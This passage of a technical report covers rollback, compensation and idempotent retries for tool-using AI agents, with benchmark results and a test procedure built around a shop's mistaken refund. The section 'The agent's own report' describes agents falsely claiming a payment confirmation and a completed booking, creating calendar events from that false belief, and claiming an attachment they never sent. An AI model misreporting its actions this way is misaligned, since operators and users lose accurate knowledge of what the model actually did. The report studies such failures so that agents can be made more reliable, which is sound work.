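For each action, RAC must identify the tool that reverses it and the inputs that tool requires. To cancel a flight, for example, it needs the confirmation number that the airline returned when it accepted the booking. A developer can specify the reversing tool and its required inputs in the agent's settings, or a tool's provider can add them to the tool's description. If neither does, RAC uses a language model to work them out.

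RAC's most dangerous feature is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for that tool. This is reasonable for a search tool but wrong for an email tool, which usually has no compensating action because its effects can't be undone. A rollback could skip the email and still report that it had finished. Perera and colleagues call the rule a simplifying assumption that needs more work. It would be safer to treat a tool without a compensating action as irreversible unless somebody has marked it as read-only.

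Other systems differ in where the compensating action comes from and what starts a rollback. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model plan the whole task in advance, then writes the plan as a program with a compensating action for each step. STRATUS, as described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), divides its repair work into short transactions and keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. A separate "undo agent" reverses those actions if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse. Planarian puts a proxy, a program that all requests pass through, between the agent and the database. It doesn't use a model to write the compensating actions.

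| System | Who writes the compensating action | What starts a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | The developer or the tool's provider, or a language model if neither has | A tool error, a timeout, or a check that the developer has added |
| SagaLLM | A language model, while it builds the workflow | A failure while the workflow runs |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, working back through the recorded actions | A worse score for severity |
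| Planarian | A proxy, using data it saved with the original write | A request from the user, the agent or the software around it |

Planarian's method is the most exact. When the agent sends a request to change a database, the proxy adds two instructions, one to save the affected rows as they were and one to record which rows the change touched. The database carries out the change and both instructions together or not at all. To undo the change, the proxy writes the old values back and deletes any rows that the agent added. It undoes multiple changes from newest to oldest.

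This exactness comes with two limitations. The prototype works only with SQL databases, so it can't reverse a card payment. It also relies on nobody else changing the same data. Otherwise, writing back an old row could erase a customer's later change of address.

A language model is more flexible, since it can propose a compensating action for almost any tool, but the action can be wrong. Perera and colleagues saw little difference in success between pairs written by people and pairs found by a model, but their tasks used tools that come in obvious pairs, such as booking and cancelling a flight. The harder questions are about policy, such as whether to charge a customer who has already spent a mistaken refund, and tool descriptions don't contain the answers. An agent like the shop's has perhaps a dozen tools that change anything, so a person can reasonably write the compensating action for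 each one.

The experiments provide little evidence that any of these systems can handle difficult rollbacks. Perera and colleagues designed a task in which an agent books separate flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. SagaLLM succeeded once with Gemini and never with GPT-5.4. Both models are now old, and three runs are too few to rank the systems, but cancelling two flights is simple compared with the rollbacks that real work requires.

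Compensation can also do harm when it runs too often. Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in a task with a permanently broken machine, and it made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before stopping. They had to modify SagaLLM to run it, so the original might have behaved differently. The tools were simulated, so this wasted only time and computing, but a real payment service could have charged and refunded the same customer thousands of times. An operator should therefore cap the number of compensating actions in a single rollback.

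### When the compensation fails

A compensating action is itself a live side effect, so it can fail. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, independently, a rollback that needs three succeeds completely about 86% of the time, and one that needs ten does so about 60% of the time.

In the pseudocode that Perera and colleagues published, RAC ends the rollback when a compensation fails, logs the error and reports it to the user. This can leave actions in place that could have been reversed. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel, and has to cancel both. RAC starts with the hotel because it was booked last. If the hotel refuses to cancel, RAC stops, and the flight stays booked even though the airline would have accepted a cancellation. A better rule would be to keep reversing every action that doesn't depend on the failed one, then give a person a list of the actions still in place.

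Guo and colleagues describe no procedure for a failed compensation in Planarian. Planarian reverses changes to outside services before it restores the agent's own files, so a failure partway through could leave the service partly reversed and the files not restored at all. The available accounts of SagaLLM and STRATUS mostly cover failures of the original work, after which SagaLLM makes a new plan and STRATUS abandons the transaction. Neither response helps much if an airline has refused a cancellation, because the booking still stands.

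In 1981, Gray proposed sending a message to a human as the last resort, and nobody seems to have found a better one. For that to work, the message has to include what the agent did, what the rollback has already reversed and which reference numbers the person will need.

Another approach is to block actions that might be impossible to reverse. Planarian's proxy rejects any request that it can't make reversible. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, does something similar for a wider range of tools. A person first labels each tool with the tools that could reverse it and how much would be lost in the reversal. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It blocks the action if the score is below 0.80.

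Such a strict rule can keep an agent from completing its task. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations, mostly for weaker models handling airline bookings. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks, presumably because the rule blocked many actions that the customer wanted. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they reflect the rule's drawbacks better than its benefits. Kang and colleagues also say that a sequence POLAR finds is a hypothesis about recovery and does not prove that the recovery would work.

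### Reversing the refund to the wrong order

The shop's mistake had three side effects. The agent refunded 40 dollars to the customer of order 7731, marked that order as refunded, and emailed the customer of order 7713 to say that the money was on its way. Each mechanism deals with a different part of this:

| Side effect | Restoring a copy | Holding back, if the check finds the mistake | Compensation |
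|---|---|---|---|
| Order 7731 marked as refunded | Puts the old status back | The live record never changes | Sets the old status again and notes why |
| 40 dollars sent to the wrong customer | Does nothing | The refund never leaves | Charges the customer 40 dollars, if the card accepts it |
| Email to the customer who complained | Does nothing | The email never leaves | Refunds order 7713, which makes the email true |

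To restore the order's status, the shop should restore only that field. At 2,000 refunds a month, restoring yesterday's copy of the whole database would erase the records of about 67 refunds, nearly all of them correct, while the customers kept the money. If the shop also restored the agent to a point before the complaint, the agent would read the complaint again and might misread the number again, leaving the customer of order 7731 with 80 dollars.

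Holding the effects back gives the best result, since neither customer notices the mistake. The shop could keep all three effects waiting until a program has compared the order numbers. It should then release the refund first, the new status after the payment service confirms the refund, and the email last. If the email is supposed to include the refund's reference number, the shop has to add it when releasing the email, because the number doesn't exist while the refund is still in the outbox.

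If the mistake gets past the check, somebody has to notice it before the shop can compensate for it. The refund to order 7731 succeeded without an error or timeout, so RAC would not start a rollback by itself. The shop might learn of the mistake only when the customer who placed order 7713 writes again to ask where the money is.

The usual reverse order would also be wrong here. The agent emailed the customers last, so a strict reversal would start by telling them about a correction the shop hadn't yet made. If the charge then failed, the shop would have sent another false message. The shop should make the payments first and email the customers when it has the results. It can refund order 7713 immediately, since it owes that money whatever happens to the other 40 dollars.

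Whether to charge the customer of order 7731 to recover the 40 dollars is a matter of judgement. An unexpected charge may annoy a customer who did nothing wrong, and a dispute could cost more than that in staff time. The shop might sensibly write off a loss this small, but it would want 4,000 dollars back. It should set the threshold in advance so that the agent doesn't have to decide.

If the shop sends the charge and the card is declined, the shop knows it hasn't taken the money and can send an invoice. If the request times out, the shop doesn't know whether it has taken the 40 dollars, and trying again could take the money twice.

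## When an agent cannot tell whether an action took effect

Suppose the shop decides to recover its 40 dollars. The agent sends the charge to the payment service, and its software reports a timeout after thirty seconds without a reply. Whether the agent can safely try again depends on what happened to the first request.

### How a confirmation gets lost

When a charge goes well, five things happen in order:

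1. The agent's software sends the request.
2. The payment service receives it.
3. The service writes the charge in its ledger.
4. The service sends a confirmation.
5. The agent's software receives the confirmation.

When an acknowledgement is lost, the service records a charge but the confirmation never arrives, perhaps because the connection dropped. The agent's software would report the same timeout if the request never reached the service, or if the service was busy and recorded the charge a minute later. An error message can be just as unclear, since a server can record the charge and then fail while preparing its reply.

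Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses the problem as an equation. Let *O*(*s*) be what the agent observes when the outside world is in state *s*. After a timeout,

*O*(charged) = *O*(not charged),

although the safe next step is to do nothing in the first state and to send the charge again in the second. A better model may guess more accurately which state is likelier, but an agent that observes the same thing in both states can't be sure of acting correctly in both. That leaves two kinds of remedy. One gives the agent evidence that distinguishes the states, and the other changes the service so that the same next step is safe in either.

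### Four ways to respond

The agent can send the request again, send it again with an idempotency key, read the customer's account before deciding, or stop and report that it doesn't know. The number of times the customer pays depends on what happened to the first request:

| Response | First request never ran | First request took effect | First request is still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
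| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read, then send again if no charge appears | 1 | 1, if the read is up to date | 2, if the first request lands after the second is sent |
| Stop and report | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets a service identify a repeated request. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and includes it in the request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of making a second charge. The key must be in the first request, because the service can't match a later key to a request that had none.

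Sah and colleagues compute the key from the task, the tool and the arguments, so a restarted program produces the same key. But if the shop owed a customer two 40-dollar refunds in one task, the service would treat the second as a repeat and not pay it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a time period to the formula. This separates the two refunds if they fall in different periods, but a program that recomputes the key after the period has changed will get a different key. It is safer to create one key for each intended action and save it in the effect log before sending anything.

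If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the action took effect before it retries. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool, that checks whether the intended result exists after an unclear reply. The check returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the wrapper resends the request only after a "no". The check has to cover the whole result, because a half-finished write can leave an incomplete record. For an invoice, that means confirming that both the invoice number and the amount are right.

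The tests of the wrapper used two simulated tasks and one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, agents that simply retried caused duplicates in 72% of runs that activated a customer's account and 76% of runs that recorded an invoice. With the wrapper, both figures fell to 20%. The wrapper could not prevent every duplicate because the information it read was sometimes out of date.

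In a separate comparison, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that read the target but never retried. It caused duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed the task in about 80%, compared with 28% and 72% for the full wrapper. Reading therefore seems to have accounted for most of the benefit, but this result depends on why the replies were missing. If most requests had never reached the service, a version that never retried would have left most tasks unfinished.

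Stopping avoids a second charge, but it may leave the job undone, and somebody then has to check the payment service's ledger and finish the job if needed. Stopping is still the right response when the service doesn't support idempotency keys and the agent cannot reliably read the result.

### Recovery on services with and without keys

To measure how often agents recover from a lost acknowledgement, Sah and colleagues run every task in *UndoBench* twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't have done the task anyway. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds in the normal run of pair *i* and 0 if it fails, and let *F*ᵢ record the run with the fault in the same way. The recovery rate is then

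Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ,

the share of tasks done correctly in the normal run that the agent also completes despite the fault.

Two programs check each run. One inspects the final state of the databases, accounts and files. The other reads a log of every request and every change that a service committed, so it can detect a duplicate even when the final state looks correct. The programs correctly classified all 72 constructed cases on which Sah and colleagues tested them, including duplicated, missing and out-of-order changes.

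The main experiment had 2,880 pairs. It used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 tasks such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and paging an engineer. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the acknowledgement was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the pairs where the normal run had succeeded. The three recovery methods, with 960 pairs each, compared as follows:

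| Method | Recovered | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Send again, up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Send again with a key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local journal of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The agent-side journal hardly helped because it could show that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it. An effect log also has to include confirmation from the service.

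Keys had a limited benefit because only three of the twelve services honoured them. On those three, agents with keys always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Three other services prevented duplicates in their own ways. Git, for example, would not create a second release tag with the same name. All duplicates in the runs with keys came from the remaining six services, which had no protection against them.

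With keys, ten of the eleven tasks that agents could do at all had a recovery rate of either 0% or 100%. The overall rate of 46.7% therefore depends heavily on which services the benchmark includes, and the shop shouldn't take it as an estimate for its own agent. The advantage of keys over plain resending, 10.7 percentage points, is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 24.

Newer models had the same difficulty. Sah and colleagues ran 2,880 more pairs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs. The models recovered 21.5% of the time with plain resending, which caused duplicates in 58.4% of runs, and 33.2% of the time with keys. These rates are lower than those of the small Llama models, but twelve tasks are too few to rank models, and the 95% interval for Gemini with plain resending runs from 3% to 44%.

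They then changed the services so that all twelve honoured keys. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and none of the 960 pairs had a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 occurred before the agent made any tool call. In the other four, the service suppressed the duplicate correctly, but the model then produced an unusable response. The models and tasks were unchanged, so this is strong evidence that missing support for keys had caused most of the earlier failures.

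### Faults before, during and after the change

All of these results concern a fault that strikes after the service has made the change. Sah and colleagues also moved the fault earlier for four tasks that involve several internal steps. The two newer models recovered at these rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
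| Send again with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Read, then decide | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If the fault comes before the change, there is nothing to duplicate, so plain resending works as well as the other methods. But an agent that sees only a timeout can't tell whether the fault came before the change or after it.

A fault partway through an action is the hardest to recover from. A key identifies one request but doesn't complete the internal steps that request began. Reading the target helped in only one of the four tasks, moving users from an old version of a cloud service to a new one. The agent could see that the new version was already running, so it only had to redirect the traffic. In the Git task, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. In the storage task,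 the service did not show the half-finished upload.

Sah and colleagues also tested the reading method on all twelve tasks with a lost acknowledgement, and it recovered every time the normal run had succeeded. But in seven of those tasks the agent could not read the outcome, so it stopped. Stopping counted as a recovery because the first request had taken effect. If that request had been lost on its way to the service, stopping would have left the work undone.

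The benchmark has other limits. It has only twelve test tasks, which Sah and colleagues repeated under 20 random seeds. Each run has only one fault, while a real outage may cause several at once. The services are simulated and store keys only during a single run, so the tests don't show whether a key would survive a service restart. Sah and colleagues also added the read-first method after completing the main experiment.

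### Requests that arrive late

If the service has already made the change, the agent can confirm it by reading the record. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) also tests requests that take effect after the agent has checked. Its benchmark, Limbo, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. It injects twelve kinds of fault and grades each run against a ledger of every effect that a service committed. Li ran nine models through a total of 25,930 episodes, telling the agents to perform each action exactly once and letting them read records, wait, or ask a human operator.

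The duplicate rates depended far more on the kind of fault than one would guess from the agent's point of view:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Took effect, but the server reported a failure | Error | 8% | 47% |
| Took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
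| Reached the service twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

(The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the experiment, so Li left it out of the combined figures.)

The strong models nearly always read the target before retrying, which is why they did well in the first row. In the third row, the read found nothing because the original request was still on its way, so the agent sent another and both took effect. In the fourth row, the network delivered one request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to investigate.

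If 1% of the shop's 2,000 refunds a month time out, the shop has 20 refunds a month whose outcome is unclear. A strong model would pay a customer twice about once every ten months if all 20 had taken effect and only the replies were lost, but about 11 times a month if all 20 were merely late. The shop can't tell from its count of timeouts which of these to expect.

In 123 episodes with a late request, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and all 123 produced duplicates. Nearly all involved services whose listings take a few minutes to show new records. The agents waited for that documented delay, but they counted from the timeout. They should have counted from when the late request took effect, which they had no way to know.

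A delayed listing can be worse than no listing. In episodes where the service had made or would make the change, the strong models duplicated 31% of writes they could check only through a delayed listing, compared with 13% of writes they couldn't check at all. They trusted the listing when they had one, and otherwise usually asked the human operator, who could see the true state.

Extra software can encourage the same mistake. Li added a layer that was guaranteed to check the target before any identical retry, but this check couldn't detect late requests either. With the layer in place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

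### Why reading back cannot always settle the outcome

Li proves that better reading can't fully solve this problem. The proof applies to a write that has a further effect each time it runs and that has no key. It compares two possible histories after a timeout at time *t*₀:

- In history A, the first request never runs.
- In history B, the first request runs at *t*₀ + δ.

Let λ be the delay before a change becomes visible to a reader. Suppose the agent always completes the task in history A within time *T* after the timeout at *t*₀. The only way to complete it is to send the request again, so the agent must resend it before *t*₀ + *T*.

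Suppose δ is greater than *T* + λ. In history B, every read up to the second request returns what it would in history A, which is that nothing has happened. An agent that acts only on what it observes will therefore send the second request in history B too. The first request later takes effect, and the customer pays twice.

So an agent that relies only on reading has to risk either leaving the job undone in history A or doing it twice in history B.

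The agent can resolve this uncertainty if it knows Δ, the longest time a request can remain in progress. It waits for Δ + λ, reads the target, and then decides what to do. Li tested this by having software delay the check. When requests always took 90 seconds, an assumed limit of 60 seconds led to exactly one effect in 43% of episodes, compared with 99% for a limit of 120 seconds.

The result was worse when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. With a five-minute waiting limit, 67% of episodes produced exactly one effect. A one-hour limit raised this to 84%, but the average episode then took about 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys and software attached them, the rate was 94% and an episode took a minute and a half. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose. Still, if an agent doesn't know the maximum delay, some requests will always arrive after it has stopped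 waiting, and few services publish a maximum.

### What can go wrong with a key

Li also proves that keys are sufficient if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for a repeat, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then keep sending the same request with the same key until it gets a reply. Any late or repeated copy carries that key too, so only one copy has an effect.

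In the experiments, offering keys on every service reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault. None of the 432 retries of late requests that used the original key produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, and from both retries where the agent invented a new key. An operator can prevent these mistakes by having software attach the key instead of leaving it to the model.

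A key's label can also mislead a model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models one decision to make after a timeout. The instructions displayed the correct key and explained that it made a retry safe. Some versions also displayed an invalid key. When that key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid one in 11, and left the rest unresolved. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study covers only four software tasks, but the error seems realistic because agents do work with logs full of other requests' keys.

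Liu and colleagues judge whether a retry was justified separately from whether it turned out well. Let *W* be the set of histories that are consistent with what the agent has seen. A retry is justified if the service guarantees that its key prevents a second effect, or if

for every *w* in *W*, the first request has ended and had no effect.

A retry can fail this test and still complete the task by luck. In the version with the "candidate" label, Liu and colleagues replayed the 40 decisions in three possible histories each. Of the 120 replays, 41 completed the task correctly, but 11 of those came from unjustified retries in the history where the first request had failed. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have counted those 11 retries as good decisions.

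### No duplicate, but no answer

A system can avoid every duplicate and still leave its operator unsure whether an action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected crashes and other faults into an agent's software at chosen points, including between the target system making a change and the agent's software recording it. The full version of the software used keys, kept a ledger of its actions, and queried the target after a crash to find out what had happened. In 200 comparisons, it never repeated an effect, while three simpler versions each repeated effects 117 times.

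Xu then switched off the step that queries the target. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes of the kind just described, the software could no longer determine whether the action had taken effect. When Xu restored that step but removed the ledger and the functions that depend on it, the software recovered from 200 of 300 faults instead of all 300.

This is consistent with Li's proof that keys are enough, because the proof assumes that the agent keeps sending the request until it gets a reply. Xu's software reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't send it again, even though the key would have made a second attempt safe.

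For the shop, an unresolved charge is a problem even without a duplicate, because nobody knows whether there is a charge left to reverse.

A condition inside the write protects against changes by other people and can also prevent a duplicate. One operation that Xu tested changed a case's status only if the case was still in the expected earlier state. When the reply was lost or delayed, the simpler versions of the software sent this request twice, but the second attempt always failed because the status had already changed. The shop could use such a condition when marking an order as refunded. But a rejected attempt doesn't show who made the first change, so the shop would still have to check that it wasn't a colleague.

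The full version had about one seventh of the throughput of the simplest version. On Xu's Linux machine, it handled 42 actions per second instead of 319, which would make no difference to a shop with 2,000 refunds a month. A more serious drawback is that the software does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of it. When Xu caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The thousands of trials also reused only 24 constructed cases, on a target that Xu had built.

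### Why the studies report different rates

After a lost acknowledgement, the duplicate rate was 53.3% with plain resending in *UndoBench* but 0.5% for the strongest models in Limbo. Most of this gap probably comes from whether a fixed rule or the model decides to retry. The naive method in *UndoBench* resends the request after any error, while the model in Limbo could read the target first. When Li had software retry automatically, as many programming libraries do, duplicates occurred in about 50% of episodes with a fault. That figure is close to 53.3% partly by coincidence, because the mix of faults was different. But the shop should find out whether its payment library retries silently, because if it does, the model would never receive the first error.

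The instructions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. Li removed the sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once and reran the same tasks. For faults that a read could resolve, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%, with most of the increase among the weaker models. Operators often leave this sentence out because it seems obvious.

The studies also disagree about half-finished changes. Idempotency keys never helped with these in the tests by Sah and colleagues, but in Li's tests they reduced duplicates after interrupted batches from 25% to zero. Li's simulated services could resume a batch under the same key, which not every real service can do. An operator who reads that a service "supports idempotency keys" should also ask how it handles a request that stopped halfway.

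How often a model repeats an unresolved action can vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of Li's late-request episodes, but in a supporting single-decision experiment by Liu and colleagues, it did not retry in any of the 128 trials. In Li's test it could make up to 40 tool calls, so it had many more chances to return to an unresolved action and send it again. The prompts and settings also differed, so the results can't be compared directly. But a shop whose agent works through long conversations should give more weight to Li's longer test.

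The studies don't all count the same thing. Xu counts a duplicate if the software updates a support ticket to the same value twice, which may harm nobody. Li counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer had still paid twice until then. The shop should decide which errors it cares about before comparing its results with published ones.

### The agent's own report

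An agent that has lost track of an action may still describe it with complete confidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The agent had to book flights on a website and add them to the user's calendar.

The agent clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited. It then claimed to see a payment confirmation message. No such message appeared in any of the tool's output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

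The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and claimed to see a page with the reservation details. It then created two real events in Google Calendar, with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Finally, it told the user the booking was complete.

The harm here comes from new side effects that the agent created by relying on earlier ones it had not verified. A person who found the calendar events would take them as independent support for the agent's claim, although the agent created them from the same unsupported belief. To fix this, an operator would have to delete both events and ask the airline or the bank whether any payment had gone through.

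Baek and colleagues found a simpler example in a test of an agent that welcomes new employees. The agent wrote in its email that the staff handbook was attached, but its tool call included no attachment. Earlier in the run, the agent had noted that it wouldn't be able to attach the file. The language model that graded the run detected the missing attachment because it checked the tool call as well as the email. The researchers found these cases by reading selected transcripts, so the cases don't show how common such false claims are.

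Agents make fewer wrong claims about an action when they can check its actual result. In an experiment with three models, Wang made tools return misleading final reports, such as a success message for an action that had failed. Access to a check reduced the share of runs that ended with a wrong claim by 27.8 percentage points. The benefit varied considerably between models, and the check helps only if the agent uses it.

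Li's results suggest that an operator can learn little from reports alone. At the end of each episode, the agent had to state whether it had completed the task and list any operation whose outcome was uncertain. In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed nothing as uncertain, so an operator who investigated only the reports with a warning would have missed those episodes.

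## How to test a rollback with real writes

In a live rollback test, the tester makes real writes, reverses them, and checks the result in every system that received a write. If an agent reports that it has reversed a refund, for example, the shop has to check the payment service, because that report could be wrong, as could the agent's earlier report that it issued the refund.

The shop probably can't get this evidence from a supplier. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* found that agent software projects seldom publish measurements of their recovery features. It also collected 15 public reports of people rolling back an agent's work, and only one described a full recovery. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that operators treat rollback as a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt.

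### The procedure

The shop's test recreates the earlier mistake, when the agent refunded order 7731 after a complaint about order 7713. A script sends the wrong refund through the agent's own tools and credentials, because waiting for the agent to misread a number could take thousands of runs. The rollback should start the way it would in live use, whether through the agent, a program or a member of staff.

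1. List every system that the action touches, including those that react to it, such as the stock count and the nightly accounts.
2. Set up a separate account on the real service, with test orders and email addresses that the shop owns. (For software that many companies share, this may be a separate "tenant", an area with its own data and users.)
3. Record the starting state of every system on the list, and the last entry in the effect log.
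4. Make the write.
5. Confirm it in the target system.
6. Interrupt the work at a chosen point.
7. Roll back.
8. Compare the final state and the effect log with the start.
9. Run the rollback again and check that the second run does no harm.

The list in step 1 can easily miss effects that never appear in the agent's tool calls. For example, the payment company Stripe emails a customer about a refund if the shop has stored the customer's email address and turned on refund emails, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The agent doesn't request that email, so the shop wouldn't find it by reading the agent's code.

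For step 2, Stripe's *Testing use cases* describes sandboxes, in which a business can create, charge and refund simulated payments. The requests go to Stripe's own software, which issues reference numbers and returns errors much as it does in live use, but no bank or card network takes part. Stripe's older "test mode" shares some settings with the live account, so a tester who changes one there may change it for real customers. The newer sandboxes have separate settings. Stripe can copy the live settings when it creates a sandbox, but Stripe's *Sandbox settings* warns that Stripe doesn't keep the two in sync afterwards, so the shop should compare them before each test.

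Each test also needs its own orders and customers. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn describes a music app whose tests, nearly all written by AI agents, shared one test user. One test added that user to a concert's guest list, and another then failed because it expected exactly one guest. Shared-data problems like this contributed to 49 failed test runs in one night. Meiklejohn's rule is that a test should create any fact it depends on. Tests shouldn't share cards either, because Stripe warns that one test can leave a card in a state that affects the next.

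In step 5, the tester should look up the refund by the reference number the service returned. Stripe advises against using its search function for this, because new records take time to appear in the results. The undo program will need the same number, so the tester should check that the effect log contains it.

### Where to interrupt

A rollback that works under normal conditions may fail if the agent's software has just crashed, so the tester repeats the procedure with interruptions at different points. Three points are useful for any write: before the service receives the request, after it acts but before its reply arrives, and after the reply arrives but before the agent's software saves it. To simulate a lost reply, the tester has to discard the reply to step 4 and then check through a separate connection that the refund went through.

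The mistaken refund involves three writes (the refund, the status change and the email), and the rollback involves three more (a charge to recover the money, a change back to the old status, and the refund owed to the customer of order 7713). Interrupting each of the six writes at three points takes 18 runs. Sah and colleagues include these points in their classification of faults, along with failures partway through a change and failures during compensation. They didn't test failures during compensation, and their set-up couldn't reproduce a crash between receiving a reply and saving it. Twelve of the shop's 18 runs, nine during the rollback and three during the original writes, would therefore test cases that *UndoBench* doesn't cover.

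The tester also needs proof that each fault occurred. In the first round of Xu's experiment, the records of one type of fault didn't show whether the software had dropped a reply or delayed it. Xu left those results as unknown and ran more trials in which the fault-making software logged each fault. Without such a log, the shop might count an uninterrupted run as a successful recovery.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

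As before, *w* is the mistaken refund, *v* somebody else's later change, and *u* the rollback. Starting from state *s*, the first condition for a pass is

*u*(*v*(*w*(*s*))) ≈ *v*(*s*),

which means that the rollback removes the mistake and keeps the other person's change. For a second run to be harmless, the state *x* = *v*(*w*(*s*)) must also satisfy

*u*(*u*(*x*)) ≈ *u*(*x*).

The first two conditions are not enough because they describe only the final state. A refund followed by a charge restores the customer's balance but leaves two transactions on the statement and perhaps two emails in the inbox. An undo that charges the customer twice and then refunds one of the charges also restores the balance, but leaves four transactions and up to four emails. The third condition is therefore that the effect log contains each expected write exactly once and no other writes. The tester should check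 the log against the services' own records, in case a write bypassed it.

Before the test, someone other than the undo's programmer should write down which leftover effects the shop will accept, such as the two lines on the statement. Otherwise, the testers will be tempted to accept whatever is left. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of AWS's guidance on agents, likewise calls for written criteria for every fault experiment, including the expected fallback and recovery time.

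The verdicts are then:

- **Pass:** all three conditions hold, and the only differences are on the accepted list.
- **Fail:** the tester finds any other difference, or a missing or extra write.
- **Inconclusive:** the tester couldn't read one of the systems, can't show that the planned fault occurred, or stopped watching before delayed effects could appear.

The shop should report inconclusive runs separately, as Xu does. If 17 of 20 runs pass and three are inconclusive, between 85% and 100% of the rollbacks succeeded, but leaving out the inconclusive runs would make the reported rate 100%.

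### Undo programs that should fail

A test that passes every undo is useless, so the tester should first run it on some deliberately broken ones. Different faults need different checks:

| Broken undo | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | The balance of the customer of order 7731 |
| Charges the customer of order 7713 instead | Each customer's balance (the shop's total looks right) |
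| Charges twice and refunds one charge | The effect log |
| Writes back the whole saved order | The final state, but only if somebody has changed the order in the meantime |
| Works once but charges again on a second run | The repeated rollback |
| Ignores the email and reports a complete reversal | The undo's report, compared with the list of systems |

The last fault could easily occur in practice, because the rule in Perera and colleagues' system would let a rollback skip the email. If any broken undo passes the test, the tester has to fix the test before relying on a pass by the real undo.

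Testing a repeated rollback is particularly important for payments. Stripe won't refund more than the original charge, so it would reject a second full refund of the same order. But undoing a refund creates a new charge, which that limit doesn't cover, so an employee who runs the rollback twice could take 80 dollars from a customer who owes 40.

### When the compensation fails

Some payment companies provide cards for testing a failed compensation. Paddle, for example, has a test card that accepts the first payment and declines later ones. The tester buys the goods in order 7731 with such a card, issues the mistaken refund and starts the rollback, which can't recover the money because the card declines the new charge.

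The rollback should still refund order 7713, but it should leave order 7731 marked as refunded. That customer still has the 40 dollars, so restoring the old status would make the shop's records wrong. The run passes if the rollback handles both orders correctly and sends a person the details needed to finish the job.

The tester should then combine faults, for example by declining the charge while the system that alerts staff is down. One common mistake listed in AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* is having recovery mechanisms that work in isolation but fail in combination.

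A refund can also fail long after the agent issued it. According to Stripe's documentation, this can happen if a bank account has been closed, for example, and the money can take up to 30 days to return to the business. If the shop has already charged the customer to reverse that refund, the customer is 40 dollars short. A balance check on the first day would miss this. After the rollback has finished in the test account, the tester can send the shop's software a simulated notice that the refund failed and check that the shop repays the customer.

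### When somebody else changes the order

In at least one run, the tester should change the delivery address on order 7731 between the mistaken refund and the rollback, and the new address must still be in place after the rollback.

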